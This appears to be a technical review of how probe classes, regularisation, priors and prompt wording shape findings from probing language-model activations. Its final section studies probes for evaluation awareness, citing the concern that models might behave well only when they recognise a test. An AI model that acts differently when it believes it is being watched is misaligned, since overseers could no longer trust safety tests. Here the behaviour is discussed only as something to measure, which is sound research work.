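There are two ways to calculate the length of the code Alice uses to send the labels to Bob. The variational code starts from a prior over the probe's weights that both have agreed on, and it gets longer the further the weights have to depart from that prior. With the online code, Alice doesn't send the weights. She sends the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed, she and Bob each train the same probe on them, and she uses that probe to compress the next batch. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process until Bob has all the labels. The online code is short when the probe can learn the property from a few examples.

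Voita and Titov tested this with ELMo on parts of speech and on Hewitt and Liang's random tags. ELMo's layer 0 represents each word without context. The lengths below are for the variational code, in kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
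| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

Encoding the labels without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits. On layer 1, the two accuracies are fairly close, but the code for the random tags is more than five times as long as the code for the real ones. On layer 0, accuracy is higher for the random tags, and only the description length indicates, as we would expect, that the real tags are easier to extract. The online code leads to the same conclusions, with 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones on layer 1.

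Voita and Titov also found that description lengths were stable across ten probe sizes and depths, so this method depends less on the exact architecture than accuracy does. It still depends on the prior or the training procedure, and penalizing complexity only helps if the class contains a suitable probe. A linear probe could not compress the same-sign labels at all, however many Alice sent. Bayesian selection of the probe class similarly trades fit against complexity.

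Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DIRECTPROBE*, tried to avoid choosing a probe class, partly because the accuracy of a single type of classifier could vary by about 8% between training runs. Their method merges neighbouring examples with the same label into larger and larger groups, as long as the region a group spans does not overlap that of a group with a different label. If it ends with one group per label, a linear classifier can separate them. On a part-of-speech task with 17 tags, four of the five representations ended with 17 groups, but the fifth, from RoBERTa-large, ended with 1,487. A linear classifier still fitted 99.97% of that representation's training examples, so a few awkward points must have greatly raised the count, making the representation look badly tangled. The method also makes an assumption about geometry, because it uses the straight-line distance between groups' centres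 to decide which to merge first.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders need no labels, but they still have a built-in assumption about the shape of concepts, as Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show in *Projecting Assumptions*. The feature strengths for an activation x are z = g(Wᵀx + b), and the standard designs differ mainly in g. ReLU sets negative values to zero, JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest values.

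In a ReLU or JumpReLU autoencoder, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary and inactive on the other. It can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. The property of two coordinates having the same sign fails this condition. If one side of a flat boundary contains both (1, 1) and (−1, −1), it also contains their midpoint, (0, 0). But (0, 0) is also the midpoint of (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so that side must contain at least one of those points, where the feature should be inactive. TopK features can be active in more complicated regions, which separate concepts by angle. However, TopK allows the same number of active features for every input, which suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions.

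Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on data built to violate the assumptions. One dataset had clusters of points in two dimensions, some of them near the origin, where no straight line could separate them from the others. They scored features by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. ReLU and JumpReLU reached 1 on a separable cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inseparable one, and TopK did only moderately well on both. Another dataset had five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, each occupying between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension, so no single small k suited all five. ReLU and JumpReLU adapted much better.

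The researchers also designed an autoencoder, SpaDE, that activates features according to how far an activation is from learned reference points. It scored 1 on both the separable and the inseparable cluster. On a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, its best features identified parts of speech perfectly, while the ReLU and JumpReLU features scored lower. On DINOv2, a vision model, it had the best features for all ten image classes tested, with perfect scores for a few, including French horns and gas pumps.

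The synthetic tests are good evidence that the architecture can hide a concept, but they can't show how often this happens in language models, because the researchers chose the shapes. SpaDE makes its own assumption, that concepts are separated by distance. Hindupur and colleagues note that it sometimes splits a concept into too many pieces, and they don't present it as the best design for every purpose.

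In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, where the activations for days of the week, ages, temperatures and colours lie along curves and curved surfaces. When the researchers moved activations gradually from the centre of one day's activations to the centre of another's, the model's predictions changed smoothly, so the curve affects its behaviour. An autoencoder can describe such a curve with a small group of features that are all active along its whole length, or with features that each cover a short stretch. The researchers found that real autoencoders tend to use a messy mixture of the two.

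This may explain why Gerasimov and colleagues found that features changed between training runs while the region they occupied stayed much the same. A curve can be cut into pieces in many ways, and the cuts can differ between runs. A researcher looking for a single "temperature" feature may therefore not find one, even if the autoencoder has preserved everything the model represents about temperature. Bhalla and colleagues recommend searching for groups of features that tend to be active together or to exclude one another.

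### Aligning a network with an algorithm

Interventions may not solve the problem, even though they test what the network uses and not just what a probe can read. In causal abstraction, an ambitious version of this approach, the researcher proposes an algorithm that the network might be following and looks for parts of the activations that play the role of the algorithm's variables.

The variables may be spread over many neurons, so the researcher first trains an alignment map, φ, which converts activations into new coordinates and back. Some of these coordinates stand for a variable in the algorithm. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies those coordinates from one run into the other, converts the result back into an activation, and lets the network finish. The intervention succeeds if the network's answer matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap. Interchange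 intervention accuracy is the share of held-out examples on which the intervention succeeds.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is empty if φ can be any invertible function. Any algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with any network, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
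- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The proof relies on the same fact that caused problems for unlimited probes. If every input has its own activation, a flexible enough map can identify the input, work out the values of the algorithm's variables, and, when mapping back to activations, pick one that makes the network give the required answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

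Experiments by Sutter and colleagues show that researchers can often learn a map that aligns an algorithm with a network in practice. In one task, a small network received two pairs of items and had to decide whether the pairs were either both matching or both mismatched. With linear maps, the algorithm's variables seemed to be present in the early layers but were much harder to find in the third. With nonlinear maps, this difference disappeared, so the conclusion about where the network stores the variables depended on the choice of map. On a randomly initialised network, the most complex map reached over 80% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. But an algorithm that starts by copying the first item stayed near 50% with every map, so even the nonlinear maps did not align every algorithm. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps' limited capacity.

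The same result held for language models. Given a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order in which the names appear. A nonlinear map aligned this algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised Pythia models of every size tested. It also aligned the algorithm with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which cannot do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map aligned the algorithm with it almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. A researcher who looked only at the alignment score would have concluded that the untrained network already followed the algorithm.

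Several restrictions can make the test informative again, the most common being to require φ to be linear. In the Pythia experiment, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues recommend this restriction if there is independent reason to think that the network represents the relevant variables linearly, but that reason has to come from outside the experiment. Linear maps can still mislead, as they sometimes scored higher on the task than the network did.

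If there is no good reason to assume linearity, researchers can report accuracy for maps of increasing complexity. As the 410-million-parameter model learned the task, maps with only one or two layers became sufficient, which is more informative than the eight-layer map's perfect score. Researchers can also test whether the map works on new kinds of input. Sutter and colleagues trained a map that did well on new sentences with familiar names, but its accuracy was low on a different set of names. This seems to me the most useful check, because it exposes a map that has memorised particular cases without requiring anyone to know in advance how the network represents things.

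The Othello interventions are less vulnerable to this problem. Sutter and colleagues trained their maps to make the network give the required outputs, so a successful intervention could result from the map's training rather than from how the network works. The Othello researchers trained their probes only to predict the state of the board. The edited network then predicted legal moves for the altered board, which the probes had not been trained to make it do.

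## How do regularisation and priors change the finding?

A researcher who settles on a linear probe still has to pick one from the many that fit the training data, and regularisation does most of the picking. Its effect is easiest to see by working out which prior each penalty stands for. Taking negative logarithms of Bayes' rule gives

−log p(w | data) = −log p(data | w) − log p(w) + constant

The first term on the right is the usual loss, summed over the training examples. Suppose the prior for each weight is an independent Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Its density is proportional to exp(−w²/2s²), so

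−log p(w) = ‖w‖²/(2s²) + constant

Minimising the loss plus an L2 penalty, λ‖w‖², finds the peak of the posterior distribution under a Gaussian prior with standard deviation s when λ = 1/(2s²). A stronger penalty means a narrower prior. An L1 penalty, λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + ...), corresponds in the same way to a Laplace prior, whose density is exp(−|w|/b)/(2b), with λ = 1/b. In the software library scikit-learn, researchers set the penalty's strength through a number C, which for an L2 penalty equals the prior variance, s². The default, C = 1, amounts to a prior standard deviation of 1 for every weight.

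L1 and L2 penalties can lead to different claims about where a property is stored. Suppose one probe puts a weight of 1 on a single neuron and another puts 0.1 on each of 100 neurons. The L2 penalty is the same for both, because 100 × 0.1² = 1, but the L1 penalty is ten times larger for the second. If both predict equally well, a researcher using an L1 penalty will therefore report that a single neuron carries the property. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, chose an L1 penalty for probes on sparse autoencoder features because they expected only a few features to matter. This is a reasonable use of a prior, as long as nobody later cites the probe's small number of features as strong evidence for that expectation.

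The same λ can also be a strong prior in one network and a weak one in another. If a coordinate's values are ten times larger, a weight one tenth the size contributes the same amount to the probe's output, with a hundredth of the L2 penalty. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured the average within-class variance per dimension in several language models and got about 0.01 for a Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 for a Gemma model. A λ of 1 is 100 times that variance in the Llama model and a tiny fraction of it in the Gemma model, so they report λ as a multiple of the variance.

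### The direction of a ridge probe

A ridge probe is a linear probe fitted by least squares with an L2 penalty, and there is a formula for its direction. Let the two classes be equally common, with labels +½ and −½. Let d be the difference between the class means, and let Σ be the covariance matrix within each class, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. After centring, the covariance of all the activations is Σ + ¼ddᵀ, and their covariance with the labels is ¼d. Minimising the average squared error plus λ‖w‖² gives

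(Σ + ¼ddᵀ + λI)w = ¼d

where I is the identity matrix. Moving the ddᵀ term to the right-hand side gives

(Σ + λI)w = ¼(1 − d · w)d

The right-hand side is now a positive number times d, so w points in the direction (Σ + λI)⁻¹d. Unequal class sizes change only that number. At λ = 0 the direction is Σ⁻¹d, known as Fisher's discriminant. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, it separates them as well as any linear score can. When λ is very large, Σ hardly matters and the direction is close to d, the difference of means.

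Take two coordinates with variance 1 and correlation 0.9 within each class, so that Σ = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]], and let d = (1, 0.5). Up to a positive factor, the weights are

w = (0.55 + λ, −0.4 + 0.5λ)

The second weight changes from negative to positive as λ rises above 0.8. The AUROC values below assume Gaussian classes and unlimited test data.

| λ | Weights, up to scale | Angle from the difference of means | AUROC |
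|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.55, −0.40) | 63° | 0.83 |
| 0.6 | (1.15, −0.10) | 32° | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | (1.35, 0) | 27° | 0.76 |
| 1 | (1.55, 0.10) | 23° | 0.75 |
| Very large | (1, 0.5) | 0° | 0.73 |

The negative weight on the second coordinate helps the probe, even though both coordinates are higher on average when the property is present. The coordinates share most of their noise, so subtracting some of the second from the first cancels more noise than signal. But a researcher who read the weights as an explanation would conclude that the second coordinate counts against the property at λ = 0.6 and in favour of it at λ = 1. The AUROC differs by only about 0.01 between those two settings, which a small test set could easily miss.

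How much the choice of λ matters depends on the activations. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives a lower bound of 1/κ on the cosine similarity between Fisher's discriminant and the difference of means, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance of Σ along any direction. If κ is close to 1, the choice of λ hardly affects the direction, but in the example κ is 1.9/0.1 = 19, so the bound is only about 0.05. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares the difference of means with logistic regression, the usual way of fitting a linear classifier. For compassion, the average cosine similarity was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but only 0.80 in Qwen, an angle of about 37 degrees. The methods differed most in this last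 case, where the two classes overlapped more and the property was hardest to read.

Estimating Σ creates a further difficulty at the λ = 0 end. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) counts between 2.4 and 4.7 million free parameters in Σ for the models it studies, and errors in estimating them pass into the probe when the researcher inverts the matrix. With fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated Σ has no inverse. In that case, as λ approaches zero, the direction of the ridge probe converges to the part of d along which the training examples within each class do not vary. Every training example in a class then gets the same score, which looks like perfect separation but may be an accident of the sample.

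### Does better regularisation find what the network uses?

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show why an unregularised probe can predict well and still point somewhere irrelevant. They describe the activations by their principal directions, which are uncorrelated with one another. Along each one, the ridge weight is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

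where n is the number of examples and λ now multiplies a penalty on the summed, not averaged, error. A direction that has nothing to do with the target still has a small covariance with it by chance. Suppose the target has a standard deviation of 1, the direction has a standard deviation of 0.01, and n is 8,000. The chance covariance is typically about 0.0001. Without regularisation, dividing by the variance, which is also 0.0001, gives a weight of about 1.1. With λ = 10,000 the denominator is about 1.25 and the weight falls to about 0.00009. Unregularised probes therefore tend to put large weights on directions in which the activations barely vary.

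Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B by probing for the birth years of named people. To see whether the network used a probe's direction, they replaced the component of one person's activation along that direction with another person's, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved towards the second person's. The unregularised probe predicted birth year more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.067 against 0.25 for the ridge probe. But swapping along its direction left the error in the predicted decade at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Swapping along the ridge probe's direction reduced that error to 7.1, and a direction trained on the results of such swaps reduced it to 6.4.

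Some of the unregularised probe's accuracy on birth year must come from overfitting, since the researchers fitted 4,096 weights to 8,000 prompts and measured the error on the same prompts. In their other network, a small transformer, the unregularised probe again predicted best, and the directions it found again had little effect on the network's output. Overfitting does not explain that result, because the dataset contained every possible sequence of up to eight tokens.

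Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing λ by how well interventions work. This makes sense if the goal is to find a direction that the network uses, but a successful intervention is then no longer an independent test, because the researcher selected the probe for it. Tuning one number leaves far less room for overfitting than fitting the nonlinear alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues studied. Still, it would be better to choose λ on some people and report the intervention results on others.

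The λ that is best for reading a property may also be wrong for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker varied λ from small to large in the direction (Σ + λI)⁻¹d, for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. They tested each direction as a probe and for steering, which means adding it to the activations to change the model's behaviour. To keep the comparison fair, they adjusted the steering strength so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was either the difference of means or closer to it than the best direction for probing. So a researcher who tunes λ for probe accuracy, steers with the resulting direction and sees little effect should try other values of λ before concluding that the model does not use the property.

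### Using the evidence to choose a probe

A Bayesian has another way to choose λ, and with it the type of probe. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, treat a probe specification P as a family of probes together with a prior over its weights, for example "two hidden layers, with Gaussian weights of a certain width". (This is narrower than a specification in the sense of a complete set of analysis choices.) They score each one by its model evidence:

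p(labels | activations, P) = ∫ p(labels | activations, w) p(w | P) dw

The marginal likelihood is the average probability that probes drawn at random from the prior give to the observed labels. The average includes probes that fit badly, whereas ordinary fitting keeps only the best one.

The evidence penalises needless flexibility because the probabilities of all possible labellings must add up to 1. Ten yes-or-no labels have 1,024 possible labellings. If a specification makes them all equally likely, its evidence is 1/1,024 for any observed labels. If another specification allows only four labellings, equally likely, and the observed one is among them, its evidence is 1/4, or 256 times higher. If the observed labelling were not among the four, the evidence would be zero, so a specification can also be too simple. The description length that Voita and Titov calculate is closely related, since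 an ideal code based on a specification's probabilities needs −log₂(evidence) bits to encode the labels.

Immer and colleagues train linear probes and networks with one or two hidden layers on each representation, such as BERT's activations. For each architecture, they adjust the strength of the L2 penalty to maximise the evidence. They then compare representations by the highest evidence that any probe achieves on each. The evidence is an integral that cannot be calculated exactly for these probes, so they use the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on its peak.

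They applied this to 28 tasks in up to six languages. Four tasks were about whole sentences, and the rest were about words and the grammatical links between them. For words and links, linear probes seldom had the highest evidence, except on random vectors, where the best a probe could do was predict the most common label. On two of the sentence tasks, linear probes always had the highest evidence. This is weak support for linear probes, because the evidence was hardly higher than for random vectors, and the probes may have been largely ignoring the activations.

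Linear probes could also overfit. On German parts of speech, weakening the penalty created a gap between training and test performance and lowered the model evidence. When Immer and colleagues gave each weight its own penalty, the optimal linear probe for English parts of speech had many weights close to zero. A linear probe with hundreds of weights is therefore not necessarily simple.

The fastText vectors, which ignore context, had higher evidence than BERT for tense, and for every word-level task in Turkish. Immer and colleagues attribute the Turkish result to fastText building words out of smaller pieces, which suits a language that forms words by adding suffixes. BERT was ahead on grammatical case in the other five languages and on the links between words in all of them.

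Immer and colleagues also report that random representations never beat pretrained ones, and they present this as a solution to the puzzle of untrained networks that probe well. Their random representation gave every token a fresh random vector, which contains no information. A randomly initialised network is a much harder baseline because its activations still depend on the words. Their closest equivalent was a fixed random vector for each word, which did better than the fresh vectors, as expected. Evidence is a good guard against overfitting, but researchers can't use it to determine whether information that is really there came from training.

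### How wide should the prior be?

The evidence has a weakness of its own, which is that it depends heavily on the width of the prior even when the fit does not. Suppose the data determine a weight well, so that its posterior is much narrower than its prior. For a wide Gaussian prior, the evidence is then approximately

(probability of the data at the best-fitting weight) × (posterior width / prior width)

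For each of the k weights that the data constrain, the evidence is multiplied by the ratio of the weight's posterior width to its prior width. If the researcher makes the prior standard deviation ten times larger, the best-fitting weights and the predictions hardly change, but each ratio falls by a factor of ten, so the evidence falls by a factor of about 10ᵏ. Weights that the data do not constrain do not contribute to this drop, because their posterior is as wide as their prior.

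Widening the priors on the weights can reverse a comparison between probes. For example, a two-layer probe might have 20 more well-determined weights than a linear one and evidence a billion times higher. If the researcher widens both priors tenfold, the two-layer probe's evidence falls by a factor of 10²⁰ relative to the linear probe's. The linear probe is then ahead by a factor of 10¹¹, although neither probe's predictions have changed noticeably.

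An extreme form of this is the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. If a researcher estimates one weight as 0.3 with a standard error of 0.1, the estimate is three standard errors from zero, so an ordinary test rejects the hypothesis that the weight is zero (p is about 0.003). The Bayes factor compares the evidence for a nonzero weight, under some prior, with the evidence for a weight of exactly zero.

| Prior standard deviation | Posterior mean of the weight | Bayes factor for a nonzero weight |
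|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.297 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 0.300 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.300 | 0.09 |

With the widest prior, the same estimate becomes evidence of 11 to 1 that the weight is zero. This is because a wide prior puts nearly all its probability on enormous weights that the data rule out. Wide priors are often described as cautious or uninformative, which is true for estimating the weight but far from true for deciding whether it is zero.

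Immer and colleagues avoid arbitrary widths by choosing the one that maximises the evidence. In the example, that width is about 0.28 and gives a Bayes factor of 18, the highest possible with a Gaussian prior centred on zero. This is a sensible convention, and it treats representations alike by giving each its most favourable prior. But it uses the labels both to set the prior and to judge the result. It also weakens the penalty for a useless weight, because the width can shrink to zero, so the Bayes factor can never fall below 1. These problems are small when one width covers thousands of weights and larger when each weight has its own. Researchers who report evidence should at least give the width and how they chose it, or better, show the result over a range of widths.

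### Priors on weights and priors on predictions

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, make the prior and the amount of data part of the quantity being measured. Their Bayesian mutual information is the reduction in average surprise when an agent predicts the labels from the activations instead of from label frequencies alone, after it has seen N examples:

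I(R → T | N examples) = H(T | N examples) − H(T | R, N examples)

Each H is the agent's expected logarithmic loss on new cases, which can exceed the true uncertainty when the agent's beliefs are wrong, so the information can be negative. This happened on a grammatical task with little data, where BERT and similar models predicted worse than label frequencies, while fastText did better than label frequencies. As N grows, the measure approaches the usable information of Xu and colleagues (or ordinary mutual information, if the probe class contains the true distribution), and the prior gradually stops mattering.

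Pimentel and Cotterell attribute the negative values to high-dimensional activations combined with a weak prior, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 on each weight. But this prior can strongly favour confident predictions. In a two-class linear probe on 768 coordinates, each around 1 in size, the score that goes into σ has a standard deviation of 10 × √768, or about 277, before training. Nearly 99% of probes drawn from the prior therefore give a probability below 1% or above 99%. Averaging their predictions would cancel out these extremes, but Pimentel and Cotterell use only the most probable probe, which makes overconfidence more likely.

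*Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) instead puts the prior directly on the probe's predictions. For any activation, the prior for the probability of a positive label is a Beta(ε, ε) distribution. If ε is below 1, the distribution peaks at 0 and 1, which suits clear-cut properties. If ε is above 1, it has a single peak at 0.5, which suits vague ones. The researcher also chooses a kernel, which determines how much a label for one activation affects predictions for others. The standard version scores activations using only linear functions, and σ then turns the score into a probability.

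The result is a distribution over probes, which helps distinguish between two explanations for a probability near 0.5: the label is ambiguous, or the probe has seen nothing similar. Wang and colleagues tested this on an image model by randomly flipping half of the positive labels. With eight or more examples, an ensemble of 100 ordinary linear probes gave extreme predictions, while the Gaussian process probe's predictions mostly centred on 0.5, the correct value, once it had enough data to be confident. The Gaussian process probe's AUROC was about the same as an ordinary linear probe's. Its predictions return to the prior far from the training data, so ε matters most for unfamiliar inputs, which may be the ones of greatest concern for a lie detector.

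### When the grid chooses the explanation

Most researchers try a grid of penalties and keep the one that predicts best. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2026) examines how this practice affects explanations, using models that distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. The inputs are gene activity rather than a network's activations, but the models are L2-regularised logistic regressions, which researchers also use as probes. Bensmail fitted 10,000 of them, using 100 penalties on each of 100 train-test splits.

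Average accuracy was about 98.4%, and the strongly and weakly regularised models differed by only 0.21 percentage points, but they ranked different genes highest. The gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 for strongly regularised models in 73 of the 100 splits and for weakly regularised models in none. CCK was among the top 50 in 2 splits for strongly regularised models and 87 for weakly regularised ones. The patients were the same within each split, so only the penalty can explain the difference. Bensmail doesn't derive the difference from the ridge formula, but groups of correlated genes would produce this kind of shift.

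Bensmail then simulated researchers who average the explanations across a grid of penalties and report the top 50 genes. The centre of a researcher's grid largely determined which fitted model the report most resembled, with a rank correlation of 0.92 over 350 simulated researchers. Averaging did not remove the dependence on the choice of grid, because it weighted most heavily whichever part of the range the grid covered most densely. With a conventional grid, HMGCS2 appeared in none of 50 simulated reports.

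The top-50 lists at the two extremes still shared about 34 genes, and Bensmail found no consistent difference in the biological pathways involved. The strongly regularised models were slightly but consistently more accurate, which is some reason to choose them but a weak reason to change one's conclusions about which genes matter. A researcher who interprets an activation probe by its largest weights faces the same problem.

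Other conclusions hold up well when the penalty changes. In *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity*, Labarta, Pahde and colleagues (2026) trained probes on ten language models that were repairing a simulated computer network, to predict whether an action would do harm or make progress. The probes beat a baseline that used the action, the visible state of the network and the model's confidence. They did so on all four targets at each of seven values of C from 0.05 to 4, where a larger C means a weaker penalty. The size of the advantage was less stable. For harm within three actions, the lead of the probe on last-layer activations shrank from 0.043 to 0.014 in AUROC as the penalty weakened, and it was still shrinking at the weakest penalty tested. The results support the conclusion that internal signals help over this range of C, but not a specific estimate of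 how much, such as 0.02.

*GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026) used probes to rank models trained on DNA, and checked 11 of them on 13 tasks with the regularisation parameter C set from 0.01 to 100. The paper's main finding about small datasets held at every setting: performance collapses when probes have only one training example per class. But the models' rankings changed with C. With all the training data, the rank correlation between two settings fell as low as 0.44, and one model's average score ranged from 0.415 to 0.614.

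With one example per class, by contrast, the rankings were almost identical at every C, with an average correlation of 0.993. Ledneva and colleagues take this as a sign that the rankings reflect the intrinsic quality of the representations. But a sweep over penalties tests robustness only if the penalty can change the result, and the ridge formula suggests that here it could not. One example per class leaves no variation within a class, so the estimated Σ is zero and the probe points along the difference between the two examples whatever λ is. The same is true of logistic regression with two classes and an unpenalised b.

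## How do prompts and labels change the finding?

Many probes for beliefs and goals avoid choosing a penalty because they use the difference of means directly, with no fitting. A researcher writes one set of prompts in which the property should be present and another in which it should be absent, runs the model on both, and subtracts the average activations:

v = (mean activation on the first set) − (mean activation on the second set)

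A contrastive probe scores a new text as v · h, where h is the text's activation and v is the difference between the mean activations of two sets of prompts, usually scaled to length 1. This leaves nothing to regularise, but v captures every average difference between the two sets, including unintended ones. If the first set is more formal than the second, the score partly measures formality.

Several groups have built probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because safety tests would be misleading if models behaved well only when they recognised them. The groups used quite different prompts. In one dataset used in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), both prompts in a pair ask the model whether it knows it is being evaluated, and they differ only in whether the answer is yes or no. *Evaluation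 Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) contrasts "You are talking to a real user:" with "You are talking to an AI evaluator:" and reports an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each of the six models tested. Nothing in the method determines which wording is right, and readers can't tell from the AUROC alone how much it depends on the wording.

### Does evaluation awareness grow with model size?

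*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that probe scores rose with size across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) reports no such pattern across 11 models. In the Gemma 2 family, AUROC fell from 0.756 for the smallest model to 0.586 for the largest, and in Qwen 2.5 it rose and then fell. Manek also reported that the best layer for the probe moved from late in small models to early in large ones. Both studies tested their probes on the same 400 prompts, which an existing dataset labels as testing or deployment.

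Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, asked whether the choice of wording could reverse such a trend. Noël wrote six framings that announce an evaluation and six that describe ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs. Within every pair, the task text after the framing was identical. Noël then built 36 directions for each of four Qwen2.5 models and scored them on the same 400 prompts:

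score = maximum over layers of |AUROC − 0.5|

Chaudhary and colleagues also scored their probes this way. This method gives a probe that ranks the cases backwards the same score as one that ranks them correctly. The table shows three of the 36 wordings, all with the same evaluation framing, which tells the model that supervisors are watching a trial.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of size |
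|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Service answering an app's requests | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Across all 36 wordings, the correlation between model size and evaluation awareness ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. A researcher who tried only one wording could have concluded that evaluation awareness increases with size, decreases with size, or is unrelated to it.

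The range by itself is weak evidence because each correlation uses only four points. With four points of normally distributed noise, every correlation between −1 and +1 is equally likely, so 36 random draws would cover nearly the same range. Noël gets better evidence by splitting the test prompts in half and calculating each wording's slope on each half. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.776, or 0.874 after a standard correction for the halves being shorter than the full test. So each wording's slope is reproducible on these four models, although four other models of the same sizes might give a different one.

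Noël repeated the experiment on six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo-2. Some correlations were again positive and others negative, but 67% were positive for Qwen3 and 83% for OLMo-2. Larger models may therefore really tend to score higher, but a study with only one wording could easily miss this tendency or report the opposite.

The directions also depended on the wording. Across ten models, two directions built from the same wording and different task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. This is expected, because the same task texts appear on both sides of each subtraction and mostly cancel. Directions from different wordings had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be close to 90 degrees apart, so the wordings have something in common, which could be the concept of evaluation or just vocabulary.

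### How many wordings does a comparison need?

Noël analysed the scores with generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for measurements of human behaviour. The theory separates the object of measurement (what the researcher wants to compare) from the facets (conditions of the measurement that could reasonably have been different). Researchers use it to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from each.

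*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates this with simulated data in which language models grade students' writing. The students' answers are the object of measurement, and the facets are the prompt, the grading model and the repeated run. Repeated runs with one prompt and one model agreed closely (reliability of 0.91 to 0.94), but reliability fell to 0.74 when Kishore counted differences between equally acceptable prompts and models as error. Using five runs instead of one raised it to 0.78, while using four grades spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

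In Noël's study, the language model is the object, and the facets are the wording and the block of test items. Some wordings raise every model's score equally, which does no harm to a comparison between models. The harm comes from interactions, where a wording raises one model's score more than another's. For an average over k wordings and n blocks of items, the reliability of a comparison is

Eρ² = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mw/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/(kn))

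Here σ²_m is the variance between models, σ²_mw and σ²_mi are the variances from the interactions of model with wording and model with item, and σ²_res is the remaining variance. A value of 1 means the comparison would come out the same under any wordings and items of the same kind, and 0 means it provides no information about which model scores higher in general.

If σ²_m is 1, Noël's results imply that σ²_mw is about 46 and σ²_mi about 3.4. With a single wording, adding unlimited test items removes the last two terms of the denominator but leaves σ²_mw, so reliability cannot exceed 1/(1 + 46), or about 0.021. More items only measure more precisely how each model responds to that one wording. With Noël's four blocks of items and unlimited wordings, the limit is 1/(1 + 3.4/4), or about 0.54. The test items are then the main source of error, so adding more would help.

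The usual target for reliability is 0.80. Noël recommends about nine wordings to reach it, but this assumes that the models differ as much as their published scores suggest. With the variance Noël measured in Qwen2.5, the formula gives more than 180 wordings, however many items there are. For OLMo-2, where the models differed more, it gives ten. Even these numbers may be too low, because the formula treats wordings as independent and Noël's 36 pairs share 12 framings. Accounting for the shared framings lowered the estimated reliability of the full design from 0.629 to 0.257.

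Noël found that differences between the four Qwen2.5 models account for only 0.8% of the variance in scores, compared with 3.2% for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo-2. This share depends on how much the models differ as well as on how well the probe works, so a low share doesn't prove that the probe fails. If four rooms were at the same temperature, differences between rooms would account for almost none of the variance in even an accurate thermometer's readings. Averaged over wordings, the Qwen2.5 models' scores span only 0.023, so the models may be about equally aware of being in a test.

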